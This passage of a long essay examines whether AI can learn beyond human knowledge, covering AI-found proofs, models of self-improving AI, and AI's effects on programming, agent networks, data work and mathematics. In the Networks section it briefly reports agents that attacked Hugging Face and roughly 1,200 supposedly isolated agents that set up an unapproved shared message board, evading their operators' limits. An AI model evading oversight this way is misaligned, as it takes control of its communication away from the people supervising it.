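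Patel replied that imitation and experience work together. Imitation gives a model reasonable ways to approach a problem, so it gets some answers right, which reinforcement learning can then reward. He compared this with how people learn to hunt in the Arctic. Nobody could work out alone how to find a seal, kill it and prepare the meat safely. According to the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, hunters copy their elders and make small adjustments. Sutton accepted this account but considered imitation a small addition to trial and error. He thought that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

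Imitating humans might matter because it can make a program succeed often enough to learn from its successes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a proof takes 20 steps, with 100 possible moves at each step and only one that works. A program choosing at random would find the proof about once in 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, attempts, so it would almost certainly never receive a reward to learn from. A model that has read enough human proofs to pick the right move half the time would succeed about once in 2²⁰, or roughly a million, attempts, which a computer can make.

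AlphaGo Zero did not need this help because it played against itself. Even when both sides move at random, one of them wins, so every game carries some information. Most problems have no opponent of exactly the right strength. Silver and Sutton use AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics, as an example. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more using a proof checker. Patel seems to be right that such a system starts from human work, and Sutton that most of its later learning comes from its own experience.

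Sutton also argued that people who start from human knowledge get attached to it and lose to those who use more scalable methods. This happened in Go, but since then companies have built very capable agents by adding reinforcement learning to language models. His other reservation was that mathematics is special. Finding a proof is more like planning, he said, whereas a machine has to learn about the physical world by acting in it. If so, even spectacular results in mathematics are weak evidence of how well AI can learn biology without us.

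### Three theorems

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, three of which it later withdrew. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company tried a single model on about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, and each solution took three hours of computing on average. The manuscripts included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and a much faster way to multiply matrices. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

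**The Unique Games Conjecture.** In one kind of puzzle, every dot needs a colour, and each line between two dots has a rule by which the colour of one dot fixes the colour of the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find by trying each colour on one dot and following the lines. In 2002 the computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured that the puzzle becomes extremely hard when even a few rules must be broken. With enough colours, it would be NP-hard to tell a puzzle in which 99 per cent of the rules can hold at once from one in which at most 1 per cent can, and the same would be true however close the two figures are to 100 and 0. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. If he is right, even a slightly better approximation than the standard one is out of reach for many practical problems.

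Proofs of this kind turn a problem already known to be hard into a puzzle. They rely on a gadget, a small construction that an honest solution passes and a dishonest one fails. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, found that OpenAI's proof uses a new gadget, which hides a very large set of possible answers behind the visible colours. Random noise rarely changes an honest answer, but it disturbs the mathematical structures that an existing theorem deals with, so the theorem applies unchanged.

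The existing theorem appears to come from Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra. Windows on Theory's *Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) described their work, with a question mark, as getting halfway to the conjecture. People had therefore built one half of the argument, and the model supplied a gadget that nobody had thought of. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, also considered the construction completely new.

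**Matrix multiplication.** An n-by-n matrix is a square table of numbers. The school method for multiplying two of them takes about n³ steps, so doubling n means eight times the work. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for which doubling n means only seven times the work, which corresponds to an exponent of about 2.81. By 2026 people had lowered the exponent to 2.371. OpenAI's proof lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25, so doubling n means about 4.8 times the work.

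Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, traces the advance to an obstacle that Strassen met in 1987. He was studying a calculation made of two small matrix products that share some of their numbers. If the pieces had fitted together into one larger product, the exponent ω would have satisfied

ω ≤ 3 · log(q + 1) / log(2q)

where q is the size of the pieces. With q = 3, this gives 2.322. But the shared numbers act as column labels in one piece and row labels in the other, so the pieces do not fit. Strassen got round this with his "laser method", which throws away enough pieces to stop the rest clashing, and ended up with 2.479. For almost forty years other people refined that method.

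OpenAI's proofs contain a result, which Li calls the untwisting lemma, showing that the pieces fit together with negligible overhead when the calculation is repeated many times. Applying it once to Strassen's own example gives 2.322, which is better than anything people had achieved by 2026. To reach 9/4, the model applied the idea to multiplying polynomials, which is taught in school algebra.

Li's short proof of the lemma is a lopsided use of Strassen's laser method, and similar arguments were already in the literature. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) note in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* that the original proof also relied on a theory Strassen developed in the 1980s. Nearly all the parts were in the human record, but specialists who knew them well had not combined them.

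The proof did not include an algorithm. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives one, but its hidden overhead is so large that nobody would run it. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) shows that the same techniques cannot give an exponent below 9/4.

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the interesting zeros of the zeta function lie on one straight line. This conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, implies that the number of primes up to x never differs from a simple formula by much more than the square root of x. OpenAI's October release included a weaker result, that none of these zeros lie in a wide strip. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the full hypothesis and a generalised version.

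Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of one that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement about polynomials, which behave in many ways like whole numbers. Stepanov's method depends on a simple count. If a polynomial of degree d is zero m times over at each of N points, then

m · N ≤ d, so N ≤ d/m

and a large m means there can't be many such points. To check that a polynomial is zero several times over at a point, one takes its derivatives, but whole numbers have no derivatives.

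The new proof replaces repeated differentiation with a chain of transformations called theta lifts, each taking the place of one more repetition. Alpöge says that he chose the direction, combining two ideas from a simpler setting and carrying them over to the right one, and that Claude then proposed a chain length of √X steps for a sum of length X, along with dozens of other things that astonished him. He admits that he is no expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his description of them paraphrases a machine-written summary. He also drew on one of OpenAI's earlier arguments, which he recognised as Stepanov's method without the repetition, so the record that mathematicians and models learn from already includes work by machines.

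The original proof was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) checked all of it with Lean's kernel, checked the steps the theorems depend on with a second, independently written kernel, and found no errors. Within five days, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic had used Claude again to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein has also written a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of several models, but it still takes thirteen statements from the Lean version without proving them.

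It is too early to say how new the ideas in this proof are. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford says the October result used many things people had toyed with, but this proof seems at first glance to have completely different ingredients. His colleague James Maynard does not yet know how much of it is deep new theory and how much is existing technique.

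According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Terence Tao said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Joining Stepanov's method to theta lifts sounds like such a connection. Mathematicians are also working through a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, humans can also prove the theorem on their own.

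### Is recombination a limit?

Xie examined 38 of the 372 groups of related manuscripts in the October release, using AI to read each group and search for earlier work. Xie's judgments are provisional but fairly consistent. Xie found many new constructions and many established theorems applied in unexpected places, such as a 2009 result about circuits that the model used in a proof about whole numbers. Xie found no new foundational theory, the kind that gives a whole field new things to study.

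A model can produce new results from mathematics that people already know. In May 2026 an OpenAI model used number theory that had been standard for decades to disprove a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports the mathematician Thomas Bloom's explanation of why people had missed it. Someone would have had to spend serious time on the problem, assume Erdős was wrong, think of moving the construction into richer number systems, and know a rather specialised theory. Few people would have met all four conditions. A model that has read nearly everything and does not get tired meets such combinations of conditions far more often.

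People also make discoveries by recombining existing ideas. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes research that uses the existing literature to predict which discoveries independent scientists will make at nearly the same time. If a discovery can be predicted from published work, the scientist who made it was probably combining ideas that were already available. The same may be true of most of what human scientists publish, so being limited to recombination would put AI below them only if they regularly do something else.

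Genewein and colleagues ask what a modern model could do if its training text were just as large but contained only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model would arrive at general relativity, since it would lack calculus, gravitation and electromagnetism. They call this possible limit the abstraction barrier. Their co-author Alexander Lerchner proposed the hypothesis behind it, that a system trained on human concepts can combine them but cannot form new ones from raw observation. Silver and Sutton similarly suggest that an agent trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, but they conclude that agents should learn from the world.

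The comparison is a little unfair, because no single person got from pre-Newtonian science to general relativity either. It took more than two centuries, many thousands of people and a great many measurements. A fair test would let a society of models run experiments, write up the results and train its successors on them. The three theorems don't settle the matter, since the new gadget and the untwisting lemma are new ideas within existing fields, while the barrier is about concepts that start a field. But they rule out the stronger claim that models can only rearrange what people have already worked out.

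Farrell could still be right that AI mostly recombines existing knowledge, but it no longer follows that AI is limited to what people could do with the same knowledge. The theorems don't show a break with human practice either, since each one answers a question that people asked, by standards of proof that people set.

### Improvement that feeds on itself

Good's intelligence explosion needs AI to improve AI, and a simple equation shows what it depends on. Let I be the capability of AI systems, with I = 1 today, and suppose that it grows at the rate

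dI/dt = c · Iʳ

Here c sets the initial speed, and r says how strongly present capability affects further progress. Take c = 1 per year. If r = 1.5, the solution is

I = 1 / (1 − t/2)²

which is 4 after one year, 16 after a year and a half, and infinite after two. If r = 0.5, the solution is

I = (1 + t/2)²

which is only 4 after two years. With r = 1, growth is exponential, and capability is about 7.4 times as high after two years. What matters is whether each doubling takes less time than the one before.

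| Time needed, in months | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Second doubling | 14 | 8 | 5 |
| Third doubling | 20 | 8 | 3.5 |

Some limit would stop the growth in the last column before two years were up, because nothing real becomes infinite. The table also shows that the three cases look much alike at first, so a laboratory that measured one doubling, with the usual uncertainty, could hardly tell whether it was at the start of an explosion or a slowdown.

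This matters for the most prominent recent forecast, which comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027". Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 sharply shortened the group's forecasts. All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the one who expected it soonest gave only even odds of it arriving before 2029. The forecasters now put the chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

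Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. In the equation, this is evidence about the present speed of progress, and much weaker evidence about r. The forecast for 2027 may not depend on a high r, because even the slow case reaches four times today's capability in two years, which might be enough to replace the best researchers. The forecast about virtually all tasks depends more on progress continuing to accelerate and on progress in AI research carrying over to other work.

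Genewein and colleagues think AI progress might continue to accelerate, but they don't give a date. They list seven things that could slow that progress, with possible remedies for each.

| Possible friction | Why it might slow progress | What might counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Useful human text runs out | Simulation, self-play and checked output |
| Resources | Chips, energy and money can't keep up | Greater efficiency and income from AI |
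| Present methods | Large neural networks may not be enough | New methods, perhaps found with AI |
| Harder research | The easy discoveries go first | Many more artificial researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | Models may not form new concepts | Learning from raw observation |
| Evaluation | Nobody can score superhuman general ability well | AI that helps to build and check tests |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public anger lead to limits | Competition between companies and states |

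Harder research is the friction that bears most directly on r. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and other economists that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Training that many people took decades. But Genewein and colleagues also estimate that the effective computing power available for AI grows about tenfold a year, since hardware per dollar improves by a factor of 1.5, spending by 2.5 and the efficiency of algorithms by 3:

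1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

which they round down. At tenfold a year, a laboratory could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after about 15 months. They conclude that harder research may be only a minor friction, at least for the thinking part of the work.

The artificial researchers would still have to test their ideas, and training a large model is an experiment that takes weeks and uses the same chips they run on. By Amdahl's law, if a fifth of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, infinitely fast thinking would make the project only five times as fast. Better judgment about which experiments to run would help, but adding chips to run more of them would be slow because new chip plants take years to build.

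The evaluation problem could be more serious, because a model that improves itself repeatedly needs a score at every step. Mathematics has Lean, which checks proofs, and much of programming has tests. A company that wants a model with better scientific judgment, or one that can govern a country, has nothing comparable. If it scores the model by the model's own opinion, it comes close to training the model on data the model made up. AI is therefore likely to outgrow the human record first in fields where answers can be checked easily and exactly, and to rely on human judgment longest in fields where nothing else can score its work.

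## What has happened so far to programming, networks, data work and mathematics

AI changed programming and mathematics early, as we would expect if it advances fastest where answers are easy to check. It is also changing computer networks and data work, which is the labelling, rating and problem-writing that people do to train and test AI. People still take part in all four practices, though in some they do much less of the work than they did two years ago.

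### Programming

In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI was generating 75 per cent of the company's new code, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn and 25 per cent in October 2024. Skye Jacobs reports in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* that engineers then review this code. In May Anthropic's finance chief said the share at his company was above 90 per cent. Rob Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI*, gives figures for other companies, including 60 per cent at Airbnb and at least 65 per cent at Snap. He warns that some companies count new code, while others count shipped code or anything AI helped with.

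These shares don't show whether engineers are writing less code themselves. If AI writes three lines out of four, engineers may be writing as much as before while the total has quadrupled, or a quarter as much while the total has stayed the same. The share can also rise because managers ask for it. Meta expected 65 per cent of the engineers in some teams to write more than three-quarters of their code with AI in the first half of 2026, which gives an engineer a reason to use AI even when typing the line would be quicker. The share may be lower elsewhere. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey by the software company Sonar, in which 1,149 people who write code or manage developers estimated that, on average, AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 per cent of their code in 2025.

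Controlled experiments measure speed better than company announcements do, but their results conflict. One randomised trial, run mostly in 2022 and 2023, covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with an AI assistant completed 26 per cent more tasks on average. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes that junior developers made most of the gains, and that senior developers who already knew their code gained little or nothing.

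METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran a trial between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. The developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask programmers how much AI helps them.

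The follow-up began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, and the 47 new developers took 4 per cent less, though both margins of error include zero. METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable because many developers refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did join withheld some tasks for the same reason.

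A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time on five of them but doesn't affect the rest. AI then saves 25 of the 100 hours. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up from the study, the study covers only six tasks, on which AI saves 5 of 60 hours, or about 8 per cent. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than its estimate, but cannot tell by how much.

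METR's trouble recruiting developers is itself evidence of a change. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI, and another compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, must explain some of the reluctance. Still, by the end of 2025, many experienced programmers rarely wrote all their code themselves.

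Later reviews give no single figure for how much AI changes programmers' productivity. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft staff, finds that most controlled experiments show faster work, while a few show no significant difference or a lot of time spent checking what the AI wrote. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 measures of productivity in the research, and a typical study uses about five of them. Most of the experiments also tested tools that are now at least a year old, so they are poor evidence about agents that can finish a day's work unaided.

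The change in the work itself is clearer. A programmer used to write a feature line by line. With an agent, the programmer describes the feature, says what the agent must not change, and often names the tests the code has to pass. Once the code passes, the programmer reads the changes and accepts them or sends them back. Google says that in one complex migration, agents and engineers together moved old code to a new system six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier.

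Reviewing is the weak point in this arrangement. If agents write ten times as much code, reviewers have to read ten times as much or let most of it through unread. In a survey of young mathematicians this autumn, one researcher said AI had made writing code dozens or hundreds of times more efficient, but it produced a lot of useless code that they were "unable to review". Tests help, but they cover only the failures that somebody thought of.

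Programmers have long judged code partly by whether a colleague can read and change it. That standard matters less if agents make all the later changes, and more if a person has to approve them. For most companies, though, the purpose of programming has hardly changed, because they wanted working software and cared little who wrote it.

### Networks

Agents, like computers, need an agreed way to reach one another. In 2025 Google announced a protocol for this, Agent2Agent (A2A). An agent publishes a short description of what it can do and where to find it, and a second agent reads the description and sends it a task. Each task has an identifier and a status, such as "working" or "completed", so the sender can follow its progress, answer questions and collect the result. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects models to tools in a similar way. A program lists the functions it offers, such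 as searching a database. The model calls one by name, and the result is added to the text the model is working from. Both protocols run on web standards that people developed for browsers and websites.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026, and more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. They declared humanity obsolete in manifestos, seemed to be inventing a private language, and founded Crustafarianism, a religion about crustaceans. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

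Then security researchers found the site's database open to anyone. The 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed belonged to about 17,000 people, or 88 agents each, and a person could post as any agent. The management scholar Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate what the agents had done from what their owners had made them do. Most ran on a framework called OpenClaw, which wakes an agent every four hours or more to look at the site and decide whether to post. An agent left to itself should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, while an owner who tells it to post can do so at any time. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation:

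CoV = (standard deviation of the gaps between posts) / (average gap)

An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours has an average gap of 4 hours and a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.16. One with gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 9, 0.2 and 10.5 hours has the same average gap but a CoV of about 1.2. Li counted agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

Over two weeks, 9,838 accounts posted often enough to classify. Of these, 15.3 per cent looked autonomous, 54.8 per cent looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. None of the six episodes that went viral began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts, which appeared to work together, wrote 32 per cent of the comments.

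An obvious objection is that an agent might post irregularly by itself, because it does not post every time it wakes. If it posts on a random fraction p of occasions, its gaps have

CoV = √(1 − p)

With p = 0.25 this is about 0.87, so Li would place the agent in the middle group even if no human had intervened. The 15.3 per cent may therefore be too low. But the formula never gives more than 1, so random skipping would not put an agent in the human-influenced group. An agent that posted heavily for a day and then hardly at all could still be placed in that group.

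Li also checked the method against a 44-hour Moltbook outage, after which every owner had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, against 36.9 per cent overall. This suggests that irregular agents had attentive owners, but it does not establish that the owners dictated the posts. Li's other signs of human involvement, such as promotional language, had no significant connection with timing, so they do not confirm the classification either.

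Regular timing is also a weak sign of independence. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people write the files that set a Moltbook agent's beliefs, personality and subjects. An agent could post every four hours, without prompting, about exactly what its owner wanted. In interviews for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), users said they influenced their agents through the material and limits they supplied, and rarely controlled individual posts. One hoped his agent would serve as a "brand ambassador", while another wanted to see what would develop among the agents.

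The agents left to themselves rarely conversed. Nearly 94 per cent of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and when one autonomous agent commented on another's post, the second almost never commented in return. But in *Autoreflection*, the philosopher Holly Lewis (2026) found three agents putting human ideas to new uses. She argues that their activity was too machine-like for a person to have been operating them. Islamic scholars traditionally judge a saying of the Prophet by the chain of people who passed it on, and agents on Moltbook reused this idea as a security check when deciding whether to trust downloaded software or a stored memory. They also used the Ship of Theseus, the old puzzle about a ship whose planks are all replaced, as a working model of how an agent can continue from one session to the next.

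Lewis observes that the agents treated these traditions as engineering metaphors, without joining the traditions. This is close to reinterpretation, since the agents built something for their own circumstances out of human scholarship. Three cases are too few to show how often this happens, and a machine-like posting pattern does not show whether an agent or a person chose the subject.

People built Moltbook and invited agents to join. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, by contrast, had operators who meant to keep them apart. METR found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had shared a message board that nobody had approved. The agents borrowed the idea of a message board from humans. But deciding who can talk to whom is one of the main jobs of running a network, and the agents got round their operators' decision.

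### Data work

Labelling is the simplest kind of data work. A worker draws a box round a pedestrian in a photograph, or marks a paragraph as violent, and a model learns from thousands of such examples. Companies often send this work to places where wages are low. In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported that workers in Kenya, employed by the outsourcing company Sama, took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for an OpenAI safety filter. One of them, Mophat Okinyi, told the *Guardian* that he had read up to 700 passages a day, that the work had damaged his mental health, and that he had lost his family because of it. Since 2024 the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project led by the sociologist Milagros Miceli, has published research by data workers in countries including Kenya, Venezuela and Germany, who repeatedly describe low pay and insecure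 contracts.

Raters compare a model's answers. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, about 40 contractors ranked answers to the same request. OpenAI used their choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score r such that

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, raters should choose A about 73 per cent of the time. The raters also agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, which shows roughly how uncertain the standard is. Many requests have no correct answer to compare with, so a good rater is one who follows the company's instructions and usually agrees with the others. Once a company has a reward model, the model can score millions of answers that no rater sees, so rating by hand was a small part of the process even in 2022.

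Since then, companies have found ways to train models with even less human data work. In December 2022, Anthropic described a method in which a model compares answers using a written list of principles. People wrote the principles and still rated how helpful answers were, but they no longer had to judge which answers were harmful. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had learned to reason about mathematics and programming from automatic checks, without starting from human examples of reasoning, though the company did use human preferences for the finished product.

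People still write problems hard enough to teach or test a model, and this pays far better than labelling. In September 2025 Musk's company xAI dismissed about 500 general data workers and said it would have ten times as many specialists. A month later the recruiting company Mercor said it was paying more than 30,000 experts over $1.5 million a day in total, at an average of more than $85 an hour. If those figures are right, the experts work about 18,000 hours a day between them, or some 35 minutes each, so many of them can't be working full time. Mathematicians have sometimes received about $5,000 for a single problem, according to The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026). Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford declined an invitation to write one because he wanted a public test independent of the companies, and he later helped set one up.

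AI companies publish too little about what they spend on human raters for anyone to calculate how much of this work machines now do. Automatic checking has gone furthest in programming and mathematics, and AI feedback has replaced human raters in many routine comparisons. Human judgment is still hardest to replace when a company wants to know whether people like an answer, because a model can only predict that.

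In 2023 researchers in Switzerland asked 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical research, and estimated that between 33 and 46 per cent of them had used a language model. The sample was tiny, but a company that buys human judgments may well be buying a model's output without knowing it.

Data work is also unusual because doing it well tends to make further work unnecessary. Good ratings train a reward model that reduces the need for raters, and a hard problem is worth less once models can solve it. In September 2025, some contractors who rated answers for Google told *Wired* they believed they were training an automatic rater to replace them.

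### Mathematics

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. Three days later 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They accepted that language models can now solve major open problems, but objected to companies using those problems as benchmarks, because solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Within a week the declaration had over 7,000 signatures.

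Famous problems used to be a good proxy because every known method had failed on them, so anyone who solved one probably had a new method that other mathematicians could learn and apply elsewhere. That connection is weaker if a company can publish a proof without much explanation. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods* reports that OpenAI did this in its 166-page paper. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the medallists, compared it to being dropped on the summit of Everest by air instead of climbing it.

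Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agrees that people learn a lot from attempts that fail. He tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11, and began by looking at the differences between successive cubes, then at the differences between those:

1, 8, 27, 64, 125
7, 19, 37, 61
12, 18, 24
6, 6

He noticed that taking repeated differences of nth powers always ends in the constant n factorial (here 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). This never led him to a proof of the theorem, but when he met difference sequences at school, he understood them much better because he had found them himself.

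Gowers (2026) nevertheless declined to sign, and explains why in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*. He argues that some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others seek understanding in order to solve problems, and he did not want to tell the second group, which includes him, that their temperament is wrong. If he is right that mathematics has both purposes, AI is a greater threat to the second group. Mathematicians who want to understand have many new proofs to study, but those who want to be the person who solves the problem may have lost their reason for doing mathematics. Gowers has some experience of this. GPT 5.6 Pro has twice solved, at the first attempt, a problem he had worked on for a considerable time. He found it strange and "not particularly pleasant", according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians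 have mixed feelings*.

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind thinks the declaration will age badly. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he argues that what counts as understanding, and even as a proof, has always changed. Mathematicians already accept proofs that rely on computers, and no one mathematician can fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups, which many people wrote over thousands of pages. Interpreting what an AI produces may also take many mathematicians, but he doesn't necessarily see that as a flaw.

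The precedent only partly fits. No individual understood the whole classification, but somebody had understood each part in order to write it. Most parts of the first version of the Riemann proof had no such author. However, after AI disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, human researchers took only a week to adapt the technique and disprove another major conjecture. So a machine's proof can quickly become part of human mathematics if people can extract the idea from it.

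The declaration's signatories also worry about where new ideas will come from. In a comment reposted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Terence Tao, one of the signatories, wrote that good open problems are being mined "in a non-renewable fashion". He added that even a rumour that somebody is working on a problem can now set off a large effort to solve it with AI, so mathematicians may stop sharing promising directions. Two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes asked whether OpenAI had used their unpublished research, which the company denied. Mathematicians have depended on open discussion, but they now have a strong reason to keep their ideas secret.

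### Whose name goes on a proof

A mathematician's name on a paper has traditionally indicated who deserves the credit, who can explain the argument and who will answer for mistakes. These can now be different people, or nobody. "What does authorship mean in the age of AI?" (*Quanta Magazine*, November 2026) reported that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, and Anthropic lists Claude as an author. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorses, takes the opposite position. Its recommendations include affirming "the humanity of authorship" and disclosing the use of tools, according to Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*.

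Crediting Claude is harmless enough as a record of where an idea came from. Holding it responsible for a bad proof is harder, because a model has no job or reputation to lose. But listing human authors does not guarantee responsibility either. One young researcher described an entirely AI-generated paper that was important to their project. They could not work out what its main theorem stated, and none of its human authors could explain it clearly. The project had been stuck for several weeks.

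In *Mathematics of the Future*, Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch (2026) propose to make authorship matter less. They expect an "ownership culture" based on priority and lists of publications to give way to one that values judgment, explanation and vision. Universities would then hire people based on talks, discussion and oral examinations as well as papers. In *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands*, Brune and van Erven (2026) similarly hold that people must remain responsible for understanding a result and standing behind it, whoever or whatever found the proof. Both proposals would preserve mathematics as a human practice by changing what counts as being good at it. Both would need funding, and some young mathematicians doubt that universities will provide it.

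### What young mathematicians expect

*Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) is a survey by three MIT graduate students of early-career researchers' views on AI in mathematics. Between 17 September and 8 October, 268 people at nearly 60 institutions responded. About 85 per cent were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. Asked whether they had become more or less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months, 69.9 per cent said less likely.

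The Indian news channel Aaj Tak's *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?* gives more of the results. Only 9 per cent had become more likely to stay. About 76 per cent expected AI to make permanent academic posts harder to get, and a similar share felt less motivated to do research. More than half of those who used AI in their research did not enjoy it.

Brandenberger and colleagues say their survey was not a rigorous study. It spread through departmental email lists, group chats and word of mouth, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. Almost all respondents replied before OpenAI's release of 6 October, so their views may have changed since. Those who said they had become less likely to stay had not necessarily decided to leave. The survey is decent evidence that many young mathematicians are discouraged, but it doesn't reliably show how many will leave.

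The mood had seemed better in July, when a reporter interviewed more than 20 mathematicians at a conference in Philadelphia for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. To the reporter's surprise, many were optimistic about their own work in the near future. They included established professors, who had less to lose, so opinion may not have shifted over the summer.

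In written answers to the MIT survey, some respondents say AI helps them understand papers faster, find known results in huge textbooks or try out several projects at once. One respondent gets stuck less often but has missed obvious ideas, because it is hard to keep looking for a sixth idea after seeing five suggestions from AI. Another has begun to let AI explain difficult arguments and finds that working through them alone gets harder each time. A third felt insulted when professors sent over AI-generated proofs to check. This turned a collaborator into a "machine checker", a role similar to a rater's, although raters know that checking is their job.

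### Reinterpreted or taken over

Programming and research mathematics both look reinterpreted. AI produces much of the code and a growing share of the proofs, but people mostly decide what to build or ask, and programmers and mathematicians still set the standards for a good result. People disagree about the purpose of solving mathematical problems, because a company can treat a solved problem as an advertisement for its model, while a mathematician treats it as the start of an explanation. Moltbook was mostly a reinterpretation too, since many of its agents were acting out people's plans and jokes. Simple labelling and routine rating have come closest to being taken over, because machines can do much of that work and the people who did it rarely have any say in what replaces them.

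The distinction is not entirely firm, because reinterpretation includes a change in who carries out a practice. Even a complete takeover of the work can count as reinterpretation if the practice otherwise continues. It matters more whether people can still tell good work from bad and refuse the bad. An engineer who approves code they cannot understand has the authority to reject it but no basis for deciding whether to. The company's procedures would be unchanged, and its records would still list a human reviewer for every change.

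The answer also depends on who is asked. If universities keep their professors but hire fewer young researchers, a professor could reasonably say that mathematics has adapted to AI. That adaptation would make little difference to a graduate student who leaves because there are no jobs.

None of the four practices is close to disconnection in Roden's sense, because the machines still depend on people to keep them running. But machines that depend on people can still escape their supervision for a time, as the agents did in July when they got round the limits people had set.

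## What each view implies for the place of humans

People can be necessary to machines without being in charge of them. Human centrality covers whether people cause what happens, set its direction, understand it, and count morally in it, and some of these can be true without the others. For example, drivers cause traffic jams that none of them chose, and parents arrange their lives around a baby who decides nothing.

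If people matter morally, they still matter whatever machines do, so the practical question is whether whoever makes the decisions gives weight to people's interests. In the table, "people" means people in general, not just a small group such as a president and a few company directors.

| View | Do people cause what happens? | Do they direct it? | Do they understand it? | Do they count morally? |
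|---|---|---|---|---|
| A welcome successor (Sutton, Faggella) | At first, because they build it | No, because power passes to greater intelligence | Less and less, because machines design machines | Yes, but with no priority over worthier minds |
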